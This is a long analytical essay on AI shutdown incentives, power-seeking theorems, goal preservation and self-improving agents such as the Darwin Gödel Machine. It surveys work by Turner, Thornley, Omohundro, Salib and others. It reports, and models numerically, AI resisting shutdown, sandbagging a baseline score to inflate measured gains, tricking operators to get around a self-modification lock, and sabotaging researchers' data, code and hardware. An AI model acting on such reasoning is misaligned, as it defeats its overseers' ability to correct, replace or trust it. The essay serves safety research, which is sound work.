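Most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards. Let γ be a number between 0 and 1, and let each reward count γ times as much as it would have one period earlier. A signed-progress agent that starts at C(0) and runs indefinitely earns

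[C(1) − C(0)] + γ[C(2) − C(1)] + γ²[C(3) − C(2)] + …

Each future level C(t) appears twice. It enters once as the end of a gain, with weight γᵗ⁻¹, and once as the starting point of the next, with weight −γᵗ. Together these leave (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, and so the whole sum equals

−C(0) + (1 − γ)[C(1) + γC(2) + γ²C(3) + …],

provided C does not grow so fast that the series has no finite sum. Without discounting, only the final and initial scores would remain, as they did on the sealed audit.

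The weights on the future levels add up to 1, so the second term is an average in which nearer levels count for more. When shutdown is worth 0, the agent prefers to continue only if this average exceeds its present level.

Suppose an agent at 100 has to spend five periods at 90 before it settles at 105 for good. With γ = 0.9, its discounted average is 98.9, which is below 100, so the agent prefers shutdown even though it would end up better than it began. With γ = 0.95, the average is 101.6, and the agent prefers to continue.

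Discounting can also make an agent accept a lasting decline. Suppose its level would jump from 100 to 130, stay there for ten periods and then fall permanently to 80. With γ = 0.9, the discounted average is 112.6, above the initial 100, so the agent resists shutdown at the start. Once it has reached 130, the only change left is the fall, so it would prefer shutdown at any time before that happens.

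The formula also implies that two agents with the same γ rank paths that never stop identically, whether they earn reward for the level or for signed progress, because C(0) is the same for every path. A score frozen at C(0) forever would have a discounted average of C(0), so the signed-progress agent values shutdown as if it froze the score at its present level, whereas the level agent values it as a fall to zero. Replacing a level objective with signed progress therefore changes an agent's attitude to shutdown without changing what it would choose if it could not be stopped.

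### When the agent can change its path

An agent that can influence its own score will rarely face a fixed plateau or decline. If it can at least hold its score steady, running is never worth less than 0, so it never has a reason to prefer shutdown. Any chance of a gain then makes it prefer to run. For an agent with a score of 121, a one-in-ten chance of getting enough computing power to reach 133 is worth +1.2 if failure would leave the score at 121.

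More computing power, data or time can turn a plateau into a growth path, so the agent has an instrumental reason to acquire them. It would still prefer shutdown to a decline it could not prevent, but a more capable agent will probably face fewer such declines. The reassuring entries in the first table therefore apply mainly to agents with little control over their future.

The agent may also be able to increase its measured gain by lowering the baseline, C(0), before it is recorded. After that, C(0) is fixed. Suppose an agent with a true capability of 100 deliberately answers enough questions wrongly to score 60. If it later does its best and scores 110, it is rewarded for a gain of 50 instead of 10, or for 83% growth instead of 10% under a growth-rate objective. A sealed audit does not prevent this, because an agent can deliberately give wrong answers without having seen the questions beforehand.

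A false baseline also gives the agent a new reason to resist shutdown. If its recorded score is 60 but its true capability is 100, it can still earn +40 by answering honestly, even with nothing left to learn, so it has a reason to stay on until it does. Operators who believe the score of 60 may also use weaker controls than an agent at 100 requires.

An agent can gain by lowering its score and then recovering only if the initial drop isn't penalized. In the middle of a run, signed progress subtracts the 40 points before rewarding the recovery, so the agent gains nothing, and with discounting it loses. But the agent can gain this way again whenever operators record a new baseline, for instance by introducing a new test each quarter. Carrying over the old score would prevent this, if the two tests are comparable enough.

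### Moving the zero point

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proved that adding a constant to every reward can reverse an agent's attitude to its own death. It studied AIXI and a variant called AIμ, which knows from the start how its world works. The probabilities in these agents' models of the world may add up to less than 1. If a model gives 60% to one possible next observation and 30% to the only other, 10% is missing. The paper interprets the missing part as the probability that no observation comes at all, which for such an agent means death.

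They showed that an agent maximising expected reward treats this missing probability as the probability of entering an inescapable state with a reward of 0. Nobody has to program in a concept of death or decide how bad it is. If all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and AIμ avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once if another action has a higher expected reward. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, death still counts as 0 but becomes the best possible outcome, because all other rewards now lie between −1 and 0. AIμ then takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

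Adding a constant to each period's reward can change the agent's choice here, because an agent that dies early receives the constant fewer times. Normally it makes no difference, because it changes the total for every course of action by the same amount. Two more periods at 0.5 each are worth 1, which is more than the 0 for dying. Subtracting 1 from each period's reward makes them worth −1, so dying becomes the better option. Designers can avoid this reversal by giving the model an explicit death state and shifting that state's reward along with the others.

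The same method works on the growing agent in the first table. A penalty of 12 per period of operation turns its gains of 10 and 11 into −2 and −1, so it prefers to stop. With a penalty of 5, it would still gain a total of 11 by running and would resist shutdown. The penalty in effect sets a minimum rate of improvement below which the agent prefers to stop. An agent that improves faster than that would still resist, and it may be the one its operators most need to stop.

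Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of continuing to improve itself toward superintelligence. The designers would not need to specify a forbidden act, which a clever agent might get around. But they accept that a suicidal agent would be dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to end its existence is a hard design problem. Such an agent would also do its job only until it found a way to die.

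AIXI, unlike AIμ, has to learn how dangerous its world is, and it learns only from periods it survives. Its estimate of the probability of death on the course it follows therefore falls toward zero, whatever the true risk. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. Similarly, if operators could have stopped an agent on any of a thousand days but never did, the agent might come to expect that they never would, which would weaken its reason to guard against shutdown. This effect would probably disappear in a system that could read about what had happened to other systems.

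### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In the much-cited *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) held the environment fixed and asked how many reward functions would lead an optimal agent to avoid shutdown. Their environments are finite Markov decision processes, which have a limited number of states and in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. They represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

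Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states, shutdown and three others, and stay there indefinitely. The rewards for staying in these states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time does better by avoiding shutdown.

Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if an agent has other states in which it could remain, at least half of the ways of shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states make it optimal to avoid shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the bound from a half to three-quarters for a toy environment much like this one. It also suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

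The same theory measures an agent's *power* in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total that the agent could earn starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer influence that reward, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only receive that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If the agent can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, its power is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random draws. An agent that survives usually keeps its power because it keeps its options.

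The shutdown result rests on demanding assumptions. It applies to agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, so that any temporary gain or loss is negligible. For agents that discount future reward, Turner and colleagues proved a separate result that requires one action's future options to contain a copy of another's, a condition they describe as hard to satisfy. They also assume a finite world that the agent can fully observe and an optimal policy, which learned policies in complex environments rarely are. Turner later came to regard optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment. The 2022 paper relaxes the optimality assumption, extending the argument to other decision-makers that can be redirected toward different outcomes by changing their parameters.

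The theorem has little bearing on signed progress. In a finite world C has a maximum, so the agent's total progress is limited and its average progress approaches zero as the run gets longer. This holds for every course of action, including shutdown, so an agent that maximised average signed progress would be indifferent among them. Average clipped progress can stay above zero, because an agent could forget and relearn the same thing forever. Counting shuffled versions of a progress reward does not help either, since most of them would no longer measure progress.

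Even where the theorem applies, what is true of most reward functions may not hold for most systems that people will build, because developers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues note that some versions may be likelier than others in practice. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) tried to connect the theorem's count of reward functions to training. According to Thorstad, they treat every reward function that would produce optimal behaviour in training as equally likely to be the one the agent learns. Suppose one of these functions favours shutdown in a situation the agent has never met. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and an unfamiliar state that the agent can keep returning to gives another function that fits the training equally well. If the agent is patient enough, the new function favours staying on. When there are many such states to swap, only a small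 minority of the functions favour shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because it implies that training teaches an agent nothing about situations it has not met. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a strong objection to an assumption the theorem depends on. It doesn't establish how well today's systems generalise to shutdown, and Thorstad accepts the concern that current training may include too few shutdown requests. In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the prediction that AI systems would disempower humanity.

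### Patience and the shutdown button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) derives resistance to shutdown from conditions on an agent's preferences, without assuming anything about how common different goals are. The first of his three theorems covers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause a press, where these actions change only the probability of a press. The theorem shows that an agent that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will reliably choose to prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will reliably choose to cause it.

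When applied to the signed-progress agent, this makes the first table somewhat less reassuring. Suppose the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one.

| Expected reward | Prevent | Leave alone | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | +18.9 | +10.5 | +2.1 |
| Plateau | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decline | −9.9 | −5.5 | −1.1 |

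The declining agent tries to get the shutdown button pressed whether or not its operators want it to stop. Under Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem, this is a failure, just as resisting shutdown is. Only the agent on the plateau has no reason to interfere with the button.

The theorem requires six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
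- It looks at least one step ahead.
- It does not mind whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- Moving probability between prospects it considers equally good makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It would rather have a higher chance of the prospect it prefers.

Most of these are hard to give up in an agent meant to be useful. An agent that didn't plan ahead at all, for example, would accomplish little.

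Thornley's second theorem suggests that the plateau's indifference will be rare. It adds the condition of completeness, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. His example is an agent whose improvement objective is to discover facts. It can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long run. If it prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs. It prefers one of the runs in the other 30 or more, so it will often have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Thornley's proposed remedy is to train agents that violate completeness.

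Interference usually takes time and energy that the agent could have spent on its goal. The third theorem concerns how much the agent will give up in order to interfere. Suppose the fact-discovering agent places no value on an extra period in which it discovers nothing, just as a signed-progress agent places none on a plateau. Suppose also that it would rather discover 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first. It will then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. The agent needs very little patience to do this. Even if it valued the next period's facts only half as much as this period's, the 101 facts would be worth 50.5 to it, which is more than the 50 it gives up.

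The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later. Developers could make agents less patient by giving higher rewards for earlier discoveries, and Thornley considers this promising. But impatience also makes an agent less useful. The agent that had to spend five periods at 90 before reaching 105 accepted shutdown with γ = 0.9 and resisted it with γ = 0.95, and only the more patient version would have finished the project. For this approach to work, people would have to ensure that manipulating the button required a larger sacrifice than a usefully patient agent would make. That is probably hardest for an agent with an improvement objective, because its potential gain from staying on has no fixed upper limit.

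Developers might instead train an agent to dislike manipulating the shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that they could be confident in the result. An agent punished for blocking access to the button might learn to avoid only that, and still mislead its operators, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that ignored the real one. Its aversion might also outweigh every temptation in training but not a larger one later. Both worries seem well founded for an agent that keeps gaining abilities, because developers would have to anticipate methods that the agent could not yet use during training.

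Thorstad's main objection is that the first theorem describes agents that nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI system might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is evidence that continuing may lead to disaster, and an agent that cares about human preferences has a further reason to obey. Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only if we also assume that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

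Like his objection to the convergence argument, this one is weakest for an agent whose only goal is improvement. A signed-progress agent of that kind has a reason to comply with a shutdown request only if the request is evidence that its score is about to fall.

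## An AI deciding whether to build a stronger successor

An agent whose score has stopped rising may still be able to make progress by building a more capable successor, either by training a new system or by rewriting its own code. If it cannot be sure that the successor will share its goals, whether building one would advance those goals depends on what they are.

The first example, with invented numbers, is an AI whose final goal is to make paperclips. It expects to make 1 million paperclips if it stays as it is. A successor that shared its goal would make 10 million, while one with a different goal would use the steel for something else and make none. If p is the probability that the successor shares the goal, building it yields an expected 10p million paperclips, which is more than 1 million whenever p is above 10%. If a successor that shared the goal could make 100 million, the threshold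 would fall to 1%.

The AI may also be able to wait. Suppose p is 30% now, and a year of research would raise it to 90% but reduce the successor's output by 5%. Building now is worth 3 million paperclips and waiting is worth 8.55 million, so the AI waits. Doubt about the successor's goals therefore gives this AI a good reason to delay, but it justifies never building only if the doubt is severe and permanent.

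### Why almost any goal favours improvement

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that nearly any goal gives a system a reason to improve itself, because a change to its own software affects everything it does afterwards. If a chess robot finds a faster way to search for moves, it plays better chess from then on, so even a small gain can justify a lot of effort. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" because he expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

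A harmful change to an agent's goals would last as long as a beneficial one. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference talk on the same paper, Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The altered agent would work against what the original wanted. An agent that foresees this will study itself carefully before changing anything, and will make its goals explicit so that later versions keep them.

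Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to write its goals as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. Competition pushes an agent to fix only the inconsistencies that competitors are currently exploiting, but a self-improving system can look for all of them in advance.

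He allows three exceptions to goal preservation:

- A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for time in which its stored utility function has the value zero.
- A very large utility function might take up so much storage that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use.
- An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and let its opponent see it, which makes its threats credible.

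Omohundro considers the first two unlikely in practice. He finds the third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more interesting. The third could matter for control because an agent might use such a threat against its operators.

If developers lock a system out of its own code to prevent self-improvement, Omohundro expects a capable system to look for ways around the lock. It might alter the software environment it runs in, or persuade or trick an operator into making the change, and he predicts "an arms race of measures and countermeasures". He doubts that a built-in aversion to self-modification would work any better, because the system could build a separate agent to run the improved version, or add a new layer of software on top of its old code and improve that. He thinks it is hopeless to try to block every route and would rather design systems that behave well as they improve.

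This prediction depends on how much the system stands to gain. The paperclip AI can compare breaking a lock with other ways to make paperclips, such as buying more steel. If improvement is the final goal, the lock blocks the goal itself, and the AI has fewer other ways to pursue it. But Omohundro does not show that the system would win the arms race, and developers might stay ahead of a weak system for a long time.

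### Rewriting code while keeping the goal

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that improves itself without losing its goal. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its utility function and the available information about its environment. It then searches for a proof that switching to new code has a higher expected utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search.

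A Gödel machine evaluates every rewrite of itself by its current utility function, so it would almost never accept one that replaced its goal. But it also has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. Such improvements may exist no matter how much computing power it has, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Its proofs are also only as reliable as its axioms about the hardware and the environment. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

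The design preserves the system's goal whether that goal is good or bad. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that has to keep finding gasoline and earns reward in proportion to how long it keeps running. The robot would adopt a rewrite only after proving that it would help it run longer, so it would not adopt code that let its operators switch it off sooner.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines more generally when an agent can rewrite itself without harming its original goal. At each step in the paper's model, the agent acts in the world and also picks the policy (its rule for choosing actions) or the utility function it will use at the next step. It can make any change at any time. The paper compares three agents that evaluate the future differently.

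| Agent | Judges future outcomes by | Assumes future choices will follow | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either its present or its future policy | Gives itself an easy goal and then cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have after the change | Resists changes by others |

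Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1, the maximum, whatever happens. The hedonistic agent uses the command because its future self will then rate every outcome as perfect. After that, it has no reason to play chess well. It may care only that nobody changes the utility function back, although it might also become indifferent to being shut down. The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, so it sees no difference between rewrites and could adopt a disastrous one without noticing. The realistic agent refuses the command because it foresees that afterward it would stop trying to win.

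Let u₁ be the agent's original utility function and γ its discount factor. The realistic agent values a rewrite at the expected sum

u₁(next step) + γu₁(step after) + γ²u₁(third step) + …,

and works out this expectation on the assumption that the new policy will make the later choices. A policy that served u₁ less well would lower the sum, so the agent does not adopt it. The theorem states that if the agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later gives itself will also act optimally by u₁. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function.

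"Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal. If the designers specified that goal badly and try to correct it, the realistic agent resists. It may also remove features the designers added deliberately. An agent meant to keep learning what people value might modify itself to stop learning, and an agent meant to explore might stop exploring because exploration lowers its expected utility. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that the program reports false wins.

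The theorem assumes that the agent's utility function can depend on what the agent does and observes in the world, but not on the rewrites themselves. It therefore applies to an AI that wants ever higher scores on an outside test, and implies that its later versions will want them too. An AI that values being upgraded for its own sake violates this assumption, so the theorem does not cover it, and it might prefer a pointless rewrite to none.

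### Small errors over many rewrites

The 2016 theorem also requires an agent that always chooses the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes this requirement and finds that even a small tolerance for error can have large effects later.

Their imperfect optimiser may choose actions whose expected discounted utility is up to ε below the best available. Discounting makes distant damage look cheap to it. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε now can adopt a policy that will lose up to ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. The only other limit is the most that any agent could earn from that point on, which is 1/(1 − γ) when each step pays at most 1. The worst possible loss at step t is therefore

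min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9, an agent can earn at most 10 from any step onwards. If ε is 0.01, the worst possible loss is about 1.7 at step 50 and reaches the full 10 at step 67. Because the agent discounts future rewards, this loss is tiny when measured from the start, but the agent may be useless or harmful to anyone who depends on it at step 67.

By contrast, the loss from imperfect knowledge has a fixed limit if the agent optimises perfectly. Suppose the agent always chooses the best action by its own utility function, but that function differs from the correct one by up to ε at each step. Its total loss is then at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 out of 10 with the same numbers, and this limit does not grow over time. Tětek and colleagues found similar limits for agents with slightly wrong beliefs about the world and for agents that discount the future too steeply. A perfect optimiser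 never adopts a policy that is worse by its own standards, so its mistakes do not build up from one rewrite to the next.

This result is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate this badly. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. Still, no real system optimises perfectly, so developers cannot rely on the 2016 theorem to guarantee that an AI will keep its original goal. Tětek and colleagues see this as a further argument for research on corrigibility, which seems right because operators who could check the system and restore an earlier version might stop the damage from accumulating.

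### Why an AI might decline

In these models, the agent knows exactly which policy or utility function its next version will have. An AI that trains a neural network has much less control, because it can choose the data and rewards but the network's goals emerge from training. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to.

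Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that the reasons for humans to be cautious about building powerful AI also apply when the creator is an AI. A highly capable system can have almost any goal, most goals make survival and resources useful to it, and nobody knows how to ensure that its goals match its creator's. In his example, a paperclip AI builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and recognises its mistake when the new system begins to take apart the first AI's hardware.

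Salib thinks an AI would rarely gain an advantage over people by copying its own goal into its successor. If the AI's objective function counts only the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that function would compete with it for steel. The two systems could instead share a single instance of the function, so that whatever the successor makes also counts for the original. But perhaps neither system cares about the function. Training on paperclips might have taught the original to value bending metal into the right shape. Its successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but by the original's values it would be a dangerous failure.

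To build a stronger successor that shares its values, an AI would have to pass on the values it actually learned. In a trained network, those values are spread across billions of parameters, and the AI would first have to work out how to read them, which is one of the main obstacles people face too.

Salib supports the claim about training with an experiment in which an agent rewarded for opening chests learned to collect the keys to them. It still collected every key when there were twice as many keys as chests. The experiment is similar to the one in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right.

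Whether an AI would act on these worries depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning a stronger system with its own goals. Salib thinks this order is the most likely. To recognise the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have others. To improve itself, it also has to do machine-learning research beyond the state of the art. Aligning a stronger system is harder still, because it means building that system in one particular way out of many. In this order, AIs would stop improving themselves at roughly human level until they had solved alignment, and people would have a chance to solve it first. If AIs learned to align their successors before they could improve themselves, they would have no reason to pause.

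Such caution would not make the AI controllable, though it might reassure people who fear runaway self-improvement. An AI that avoids creating a successor because the successor might have different goals has the same reason to stop its developers from creating one or from retraining the AI itself. Salib suggests that AIs might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or damage their hardware, partly because developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. He presents this sabotage as a way AI might save people from building superintelligence, but it would also mean that developers could no longer correct or replace their own systems.

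### Would the caution last?

Some goals may be easier to pass on than Salib assumes. A system governed by a short, explicit utility function, as a Gödel machine would be, can copy that function exactly into its successor. This doesn't help a trained network whose behaviour follows from something more complicated than the function its designers wrote down. Salib's argument therefore still holds for systems produced mainly by training, but is much weaker for systems that run on explicit goals.

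An AI can also become more capable without changing its goals. It could add faster processors and more memory, or connect itself to a calculator or search engine. Salib accepts that better hardware carries relatively little risk, but he thinks it might require something as conspicuous as building a semiconductor factory, which people could notice. He adds that speed alone could change a system's priorities, since a simulated human brain running at very high speed would face different opportunities from the original and would struggle with a slow world. His argument about speed is reasonable for enormous increases, but his argument about conspicuousness is less convincing because an AI could rent existing computers.

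An AI could also gain capability by copying itself. Exact copies have the same goals, but Salib points out that if an AI wants to maximise the metal *it* bends, its copy is a competitor. He also notes that large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended. An AI might reduce both risks by deleting each copy after it finishes its task and forbidding copies to copy themselves. Through hardware and copying, a cautious AI could gain a great deal of capability without training a successor. Salib's argument is therefore better read as a claim about changes that could alter an AI's goals than as a claim about self-improvement in general.

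Even for those changes, almost every AI has to be cautious. If 100 AIs could improve themselves and each had an independent 95% chance of declining, the chance that all would decline would be about 0.6%. A cautious AI that knows this has less reason to wait. The paperclip AI valued a year's delay at 8.55 million paperclips and building immediately at 3 million. If there is a 70% chance that a rival will take all the steel during that year, the delay is worth only about 2.6 million, so the AI builds its successor now.

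Salib replies that AIs might cooperate better than people do. They could show one another their code, exact copies could predict one another's choices, and at first very few AIs would have to agree. This is plausible for several copies of one model. Cooperation would be harder for AIs from different developers because, as Salib acknowledges, they would have to understand the relevant parts of one another's code.

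Developers can order the improvement themselves. If one model declines, they can train it to comply or use another, and competition between developers gives them a reason to do so. Salib recognises that people could waste the pause by pushing AI past human level on their own, and he calls it a serious danger that they might do so with narrow AI tools that are unaware of their own goals. He explains well why a careful AI might hesitate if the choice were its own, but his argument is a weak basis for predicting that AI progress will slow down.

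### When any stronger successor counts as success

Now suppose the AI's final goal is improvement, and it counts a successor's capability as progress. The AI's own capability is 100 and would eventually reach 110 without a successor. A successor with some other goal would reach 200, and one that also valued improvement would reach 400. The table compares this AI's signed progress with the paperclip AI's output.

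| Outcome | Paperclip AI | AI that values improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No successor | 1 million | +10 |
| Successor with a different goal | 0 | +100 |
| Successor with the same goal | 10 million | +300 |

Salib expects an AI to decline to build a stronger successor because the successor might not share its goal. This reason applies to the paperclip AI, which would lose everything if its successor had a different goal. It does not apply to an AI whose objective rewards self-improvement or growth, because building the successor counts as success for that AI even if it is certain that the successor will not share its goal.

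Goal preservation does not restrain such an AI either. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent protects its goal only because future versions with the same goal will achieve more of what it wants now. If an indifferent or hostile successor would achieve enough of what the agent wants, the agent does not need to protect its goal.

The successor's goals may still affect when the AI builds it. In the table, an AI might wait, as the paperclip AI did, if a short delay would greatly improve its chances of +300. But if Omohundro is right that nearly any goal leads a capable system to improve itself, a successor with different goals will also keep improving. That would narrow the gap between +100 and +300 and weaken the reason to wait.

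An AI that values improvement has one less reason than a paperclip maker to be careful about what it creates, though it is not clearly harder to switch off. The paperclip maker is cautious because a successor might not share its goal, so its caution protects people only by accident. Without that caution, an AI might hand its resources to a system whose goals nobody has checked, and its operators would have to learn to control the new system from scratch.

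This reasoning assumes that the AI values capability itself. If its training had instead taught it to value a specific goal, such as solving difficult coding problems, it would have the same reason to hesitate as the paperclip maker, since a successor might not share that goal.

### Which self has to improve

"Self-improvement" could mean improving the copy running now, the lineage of systems descended from it, or any capable system at all. These meanings lead to different behaviour once a successor is ready to replace the original.

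Suppose the original will be switched off when the successor starts. An AI that wants only its own copy to improve refuses, because it would lose +10 and gain nothing from the successor's progress. An AI that wants its lineage to improve gains +100 or more, so it accepts. But it may refuse to be replaced by a stronger model that developers trained separately, because that model is outside its lineage. An AI that values capability anywhere accepts both replacements.

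The table assumes that the AI still expects progress if nobody interferes.

| What has to improve | Replacement by its own successor | Replacement by an unrelated stronger model | A halt to all AI improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| This copy | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Its lineage | Accepts | Resists | Resists |
| Any capable system | Accepts | Accepts | Resists |

An AI with an ordinary goal might accept replacement too. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* notes that if two AIs have the same goals, the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control. Salib thinks an AI might gladly be replaced by a successor perfectly aligned with its highest priorities. But an AI that makes paperclips would have to know its successor's goals, whereas an AI that valued any capable system would need to know only how capable its successor was, which is much easier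 to test.

It is hard to say what a trained AI would count as itself. Salib expects AIs to learn goals that refer to themselves by default, because rewarding a system for what others do teaches it very little. That suggests a trained AI would want its own score to rise. But training changes a system's parameters at every step, so a slightly different version earns each reward. A goal learned this way could refer to the running copy, the stored parameters, or whatever version comes next.

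An AI that cares only about the copy now running also has to decide how much that copy can change and still be the same system. A new processor probably wouldn't make it a different system, but retraining on new data might. Salib sets this question aside because he is concerned only with whether the AI's goals carry over. That works for a goal such as making paperclips, which any system could pursue. But an AI that wants *itself* to improve needs an answer to know what would count as success.

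Developers might use an AI's willingness to be replaced by offering it a stronger successor that is also safer. This would work only if the safer system were more capable, and often it will not be, for instance when developers want to remove a dangerous skill or go back to a version they understood better. Under all three meanings, an AI that expects to lose progress would have a reason to resist such a correction. The AI that values capability anywhere would be the easiest to retire in favour of a stronger model, but it would also have reason to interfere with the widest range of human decisions, because it would count a pause at any laboratory as a loss.

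## Coding agents that rewrite themselves to score higher

A *coding agent* is a language model plus the software that gives it instructions, tools and a way of working through programming tasks. That software is code, so a capable agent can edit it to produce successors. An outside program can then test the successors and select which ones to build on.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites itself to score higher. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only after proving it useful, which is rarely possible for a real agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead makes the change, then tests the new version on coding problems.

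### One round of the loop

The system keeps an archive of agents. At first, the archive contains one simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round has four steps:

1. An outside program picks a parent from the archive. The choice is random, but agents with high scores and few working offspring have better odds.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
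3. The parent edits its own code to add the improvement, which creates a new agent.
4. The outside program tests the new agent on a benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Let α be the share of benchmark tasks that an agent solves and n the number of its offspring that can edit code. The program picks each agent with a probability proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

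An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth of the tasks gets 0.047, so the program is about ten times as likely to pick the first. Once the first agent has nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05 and the program is almost equally likely to pick either.

A new agent doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. Keeping such agents improved the results. The full system reached 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, while a variant that always built on the best scorer reached 39.7% and one that kept only the latest agent reached 23.0%. Self-editing also helped, as a variant in which the original agent made all the edits reached only 39.0%.

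The selection rule depends on the level of an agent's score, and applying the rule repeatedly produces improvement. An agent with a perfect score can no longer become a parent, so the loop would run out of parents if every agent solved the whole benchmark.

### Scores and what transferred

The main runs lasted 80 rounds and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to edit the agents. The best agent raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search, from 14.0% to 38.0%, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Picking the winner by its score on a small sample is likely to overstate the gain somewhat.

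The useful changes were ordinary engineering. The agents learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt. Since the starting agent was deliberately simple, part of the gain probably came from adding features that human-designed agents already had. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

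Zhang, Hu and colleagues then tested the best agents with other language models and on the benchmark that the search had not used.

| Search used | Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
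| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to other models. The one that evolved on Polyglot, which was tested with o3-mini during the search, gained only about one point with either Claude model. Its changes may mostly have compensated for o3-mini's weaknesses. The evidence that improvements generalise across models is therefore much stronger for SWE-bench than for Polyglot.

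### A perfect score for removing the evidence

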